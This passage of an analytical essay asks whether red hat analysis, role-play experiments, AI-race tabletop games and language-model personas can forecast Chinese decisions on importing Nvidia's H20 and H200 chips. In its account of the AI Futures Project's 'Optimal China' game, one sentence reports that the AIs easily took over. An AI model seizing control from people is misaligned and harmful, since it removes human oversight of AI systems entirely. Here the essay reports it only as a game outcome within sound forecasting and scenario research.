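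> We should neither ban the chip nor welcome it. The ministries should discourage large orders while our own chipmakers catch up. If our laboratories run seriously short of chips, we can let some in.

**The planning ministry.** *What does the leadership expect from me?* Progress on Chinese chips. *How will the companies respond?* They will buy everything they can before anyone stops them. *What if I am wrong?* If I wave the imports through and Huawei's orders dry up, the leadership will blame me. If I hold them back and some company's model disappoints, the company will probably take the blame. The ministry would advise:

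> We recommend against unrestricted purchases. The Americans themselves call this chip an old product, and each one a company installs takes an order away from a Chinese maker. Companies should use domestic chips wherever those can do the work. We can tell them this privately, without publishing a rule.

**A large AI company.** *What do my customers expect?* Models as good as our competitors'. *How will the United States respond?* It banned this chip in April and could do so again. *Does this have to be decided now?* Yes, for that reason. An executive would tell the board:

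> We should order as many H20s as Nvidia will sell us and ask for early delivery. Our engineers have built everything on Nvidia's software, and moving it would take months. We should also buy some Huawei chips and make sure the ministry hears about it. If officials ask us to cut the Nvidia order, we will cut it.

The group would then compare four outcomes: Beijing could let companies buy freely, ban the chip publicly, quietly discourage purchases, or hold out for a better chip. Free purchase satisfies only the company. A public ban could upset the magnet deal and would be embarrassing to reverse. Holding out is plausible, but the leader can do that while discouraging purchases. The group would therefore forecast that companies will place large orders, officials will press them to buy less without announcing a ban, and the companies will mostly obey. It would expect Beijing to relax if the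 shortage of computing power becomes serious.

This matches events rather well, which is a reason to suspect hindsight. The leader's last sentence, about letting some chips in, is very close to what Beijing did a year later, and someone writing in July 2025 might easily have left it out. The choice of roles is suspect too, because it is now obvious that the companies and the state wanted different things, but a group doing the exercise that day might have had one person play "China".

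Hindsight also affects which facts look important. If Beijing had just given up something valuable in the magnet deal to get the H20 back, a sensible analyst might have expected it to accept the chips. In the reconstruction, the deal is only a reason to avoid a public ban, and it is hard to be sure that anyone would have given it so little weight at the time.

Even with hindsight, the forecast gives no dates, which is a weakness. "If the shortage becomes serious" could mean September 2025 or 2028. A reader of the leader's draft might also have expected Beijing to accept the far better H200 soon after Trump offered it, but Beijing held back almost all H200s for about seven months. To be worth testing, the forecast needed to specify how many chips and by when.

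### Would a plain reading have done as well?

An analyst could have predicted from Chinese policy, without any role play, that officials would resist a large inflow of American chips, because Beijing had long pushed to build its own chip industry. That prediction covers most of what the red hat exercise produced, and reading policy takes much less work and leaves less room for invention.

The policy was less useful for predicting when Beijing would compromise. Feng's analysts call the July 2026 decision a "middle-ground solution", meant to relieve a temporary bottleneck in training while Chinese chipmakers improve. Self-reliance can explain both refusing chips and buying a few to gain time. To predict which Beijing would choose, an analyst needed to know how many chips Huawei could make and how short of chips the labs were, and could not have learned either by pretending to be Xi.

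Beijing may also have been bargaining, since a buyer who seems eager gets a worse deal. Washington did offer the H200 after Beijing snubbed the H20, but if Beijing had only wanted a better chip, it should have taken that one. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, the next generation, which Washington still bans, though a shortage would explain the small purchases of summer 2026 at least as well.

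Beijing's reaction to the latest American rule suggests that it also cared about who controlled the supply. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department put new limits on chip sales abroad. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes them as aimed at third-party data centres, and some cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry objected strongly the next day. Beijing had itself spent months keeping American chips out of China, but its protest makes sense if it wants Chinese companies to use American chips abroad while Chinese chipmakers keep the home market.

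Red hat analysis might have helped with the word "addicted", since a reader of policy documents could have missed what it would mean in Beijing. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting", according to the Financial Times account that Tom's Hardware relays, and the insult seems to have sharpened the campaign against the H20 and may explain some of the speed and anger of the first response. But regulators already had reasons to push companies towards Chinese chips, and they also held back the H200, a different chip that Trump offered five months later. An analyst who treated the insult as the main cause would have expected Beijing to be much more welcoming once the anger had passed.

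## Games and experiments in which people play the other side

The chip sales are a single case, so they can't show whether imagining yourself in an opponent's place generally improves a forecast. Green and Armstrong tested that advice in their experiment on role thinking, published in full in 2011. They asked people to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by thinking about how the parties would see the situation. Random guessing would have got 28 per cent right. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, got 31 per cent of their 101 forecasts right, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students got 33 per cent of their 107 right.

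The experiment had only about a hundred forecasts per group, so it could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but not a large one. Other novices then played the parties in the same conflicts and dealt with one another, a method called simulated interaction. Their choices matched the real decisions 60 per cent of the time.

### Thinking alone and playing it out

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared forecasts by game theorists with forecasts from role playing. Green and Armstrong first asked 77 people, mostly academics and students, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for novices playing roles. Over eight conflicts, the game theorists' forecasts were right 31 per cent of the time and the role players' 62 per cent.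 Students who used only their own judgement did as well as the game theorists, and the more experienced theorists did no better than the others.

Only one of the eight was a conflict between governments. In 1975 Syria began filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water into Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. Forecasters had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Syria released more water. About half the students who used unaided judgement predicted this, as did six of the eight game theorists and nine of the ten groups that role-played the conflict.

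Playing the conflict out probably helps because each player has to decide only what one side will do. A student playing Syria responds to Iraq's threat once it has been made. Someone thinking alone has to guess what Iraq will threaten, how Syria will respond and what Iraq will do next, and one bad guess can spoil the forecast.

In red hat analysis, as Heuer and Pherson describe it, a group speaks as the foreign leader, but nobody has to play an opponent who responds. An opponent would be easy to add and would improve the exercise. In July 2025, for example, someone playing China's planning ministry could have called in someone playing an AI company and asked why Huawei's chips weren't good enough.

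### How far this applies to red hat analysis

Green disguised the names of the parties and discarded the answers of anyone who identified the real conflict. This was sensible, because those people might have remembered how it ended. But the disguise also stopped the forecasters from using anything they knew about Syria's rulers, and Heuer and Pherson consider that kind of knowledge essential. The forecasters could do little more than ask what they themselves would do in the parties' position, a question the textbook tells organisers to avoid.

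Expertise might not have helped them. Green and Armstrong's *Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices or than guessing, and long experience didn't help. A Syria specialist might still do well on a conflict openly about Syria, but experiments with disguised conflicts can't test that.

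The success of simulated interaction may not carry over to Chinese decisions on AI. Armstrong (2001) advises in *Role Playing* that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Most of Green's conflicts were over things like nurses' pay, a telephone company takeover and Dutch artists' demands for public money, and none concerned AI. Students can probably imagine being a nurse or a manager fairly well, but it is much harder to find players who resemble the Politburo.

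Participants also chose their answers from a list, and for six of the eight conflicts Green compiled the list after the conflict was over. The right answer was therefore always on the list, whereas real analysts have to think of it themselves. An analyst in July 2025 who considered only whether Beijing would buy the chips or ban them could have reasoned perfectly and still been wrong.

These experiments are good evidence against thinking alone about a conflict between strangers, but much weaker evidence against a specialist doing red hat analysis of a known leader. The intelligence agencies could have tested how well specialists do this. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce), the RAND review mentioned earlier, found only a few relevant studies of structured techniques, with mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured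 testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 study, a method for weighing evidence against rival hypotheses reduced bias only among people with no intelligence background. None of the experiments the review describes tested red hat analysis.

The reviewers also read 63 intelligence documents and describe only one that resembles a red hat exercise. It presented scenarios from a foreign government's viewpoint, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the agency had reports of that government considering them or whether analysts had invented them by imagining themselves as its leaders. A policymaker would badly need to know the difference.

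### Who plays China?

In games about AI rivalry, people deal with one another, so these games look more promising than role thinking. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a discussion game in which players take official roles and respond to a scenario. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team devises up to two policy actions and decides where to put its research effort. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

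Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight online. The other seven were in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore, and none was in China. At least 39 games included people with expertise in AI, but the paper's description of the players doesn't mention expertise on China. The facilitators noticed that many players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, and they doubt that confident portrayals were necessarily accurate. They also found that Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so Americans are unlikely to find it easier to play Xi.

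The Chinese government in these games was typically more consistent than the American one and took AI safety at least as seriously. Some of this came from the rules, since the American team faced an election every two turns, with the result decided partly by dice. Some may have come from the players. All five games held at conferences were at effective altruism meetings, where many people worry about AI wiping out humanity. These players may have attributed their own fears to Beijing, which would be mirror imaging.

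The players also tended to treat China as a single actor. The organisers had introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the two spent most of their turns planning together at the same table. Real Chinese companies do defer to the state, but the H20 episode showed that the two can want very different things. Because the teams cooperated from the start, the game couldn't show what happens when a company and the state disagree.

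The designers of Intelligence Rising describe it as primarily educational, meant for exploring plausible futures and making people aware of AI's dangers, and it seems well suited to that. But they also report that running the games made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. That view rests partly on China's responsible behaviour in the games, which reflects how mostly Western players imagined China. The designers acknowledge other weaknesses too. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and reported on it, and they filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games.

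Nobody plays China in RAND's exercises, which avoids the problem of playing it badly. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players are advisers to the American president. They first receive an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants the government's support. RAND ran this scenario, Two Moonshots, six times.

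The players argued over whether either claim was credible and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, while those more worried about AI safety were more willing to seek an understanding with Beijing. The game is useful for finding out how Washington might cope, but Beijing's decision is scripted. Players may therefore come away thinking such a decision is likely, although nobody has produced public evidence of a Chinese programme like this. RAND could add a Chinese team and let it decide whether to launch the programme, though some runs might then produce no crisis to discuss.

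Girven, who also worked on the review of structured techniques, describes the goal of RAND's series of games as "not prediction but preparedness". According to Girven, RAND had run 52 two-hour games across nine scenarios.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a version of its tabletop exercise called "Optimal China", in which the organisers decide in advance that China's leaders are competent, fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and refuse to accept American dominance of AI. In one game the AIs easily took over. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, and nothing to offer an American government that didn't share its fears. In another version, where the American government wanted a pause, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits.

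The players kept their identities private, so outsiders can't judge what the person playing China knew about the country. This matters less here than in Intelligence Rising, because the game explores what a China with these aims could achieve, not whether the real China has them. A single game is weak evidence even of what such a China could achieve. Its scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived, and an organiser thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more boldly.

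### From exploring to forecasting

None of these organisers presents the game as a forecast of what Beijing will do, and they are right not to. An exploratory game is worth playing if it turns up a possibility nobody had considered, even an unlikely one, but a forecasting game is worth playing only if the players' decisions match Beijing's more often than a cheaper method's predictions would.

Repetition makes a large difference to accuracy. Green found that a single simulated interaction was right 62 per cent of the time, but the most common result across all runs of a conflict was right for seven of eight conflicts. Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising don't provide that kind of repetition, because players invented their own actions and facilitators ruled on them differently. RAND did repeat one scenario, but its players were making decisions for the United States.

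A forecasting game about the H200 would have been quite easy to set up. In December 2025, ten groups could each have played the planning ministry, the chipmakers, the AI companies and Washington, with people who read Chinese and knew the industry in the Chinese roles. Each group would have decided how many of the chips Beijing would let in by the end of June, and anyone could have checked the answer six months later. One good result wouldn't have proved much, but we would have learned more about modelling Beijing from a dozen such games on different decisions than from all the exercises described above.

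### Language models as foreign leaders

One attraction of having language models play the leaders is that software could run a game like that hundreds of times in an afternoon. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the CIA had spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual foreign presidents and prime ministers. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put it into use. The article gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders are right.

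The best public test against real decisions uses votes in the European Parliament. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), Kreutner and colleagues gave language models descriptions of individual members and had them predict how each would vote. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports their result as a weighted F1 of 0.793. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, penalising both false alarms and misses, and the weighting gives common kinds of vote more influence.

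The result is respectable, but members of the European Parliament are much easier to model than Xi, because they debate and vote in public and their national party is the main influence on them. Even so, the models leaned towards the centre-left when playing politicians who didn't. They stayed in role better when they wrote an open answer before choosing an option, which gives some support to Heuer and Pherson's advice to have participants draft what the adversary would write.

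Models have done worse in simulated crises. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), researchers in 2024 gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. They also failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents, and a virtual leader that can't do that is useless. Today's models are far more capable, so the same test might give different results now.

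A model may also keep its own habits when it plays a role. *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier tournament of a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, in which Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. The paper found striking parallels when newer models played out nuclear crises. An analyst who asked all three companies' models to play Xi might therefore get three different portrayals, and learn mostly how each company's model behaves.

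*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with business school students in four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models got the same briefings and menu of actions as the students, and had to justify each choice. This is a careful test of whether models behave like people, but even a model that matched the students perfectly would only predict what business school students would do. An analyst would still have to show that Chinese leaders think as those students do.

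Mirror imaging could enter such a model through its training text. Nobody has published the Politburo's private arguments, so a model playing Xi has to rely on what other people have written about him and on what the Party chooses to release. Many of the people who write about him in English are Western journalists and analysts. If they assume that any leader would race for AGI, the model may repeat that assumption in the first person as Xi, which makes it sound like inside knowledge. In Chinese, its answers may follow the official line instead.

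Some evidence suggests that language matters in this way. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that asking about US–China tensions in Mandarin instead of English moved every model's answers towards China, wherever its developer was based. The paper suggests that the training text is responsible but doesn't claim to prove it. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes the bias mostly to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers, and finds that the language of the question amplifies the bias. If that is right, a virtual Xi may partly reflect the views of the people who tuned the model.

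Using a Chinese model wouldn't solve the problem, because its biases wouldn't obviously match Xi's. In the same paper, Alibaba's Qwen strongly favoured China over Japan and the United States, while another Chinese model, Baichuan, favoured China only over Venezuela and Indonesia.

Telling a model to be Chinese can produce a caricature. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), researchers told models to answer as "a Chinese patriot", and the answers shifted towards China, often dramatically. Such a caricature repeats the attribution error, which is to explain decisions by character and overlook circumstances. A patriot of that kind might have refused every American chip on principle, but the real government let some in because its companies were short of computing power.

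A game between models may not help much if the same model plays both Washington and Beijing, because both sides then start from the same assumptions. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* cites a 2025 experiment in which models debating one another drifted towards left-leaning positions even when researchers had given them opposing identities.

Past decisions are a poor test of any of these systems. The training data of a model built in 2026 probably includes reports that Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, so if the model "predicts" this from the news of 15 July 2025, it may only be repeating those reports. Green could ask his participants whether they recognised a conflict and discard the answers of those who did. With a model, it is safer to record its forecast before Beijing decides.
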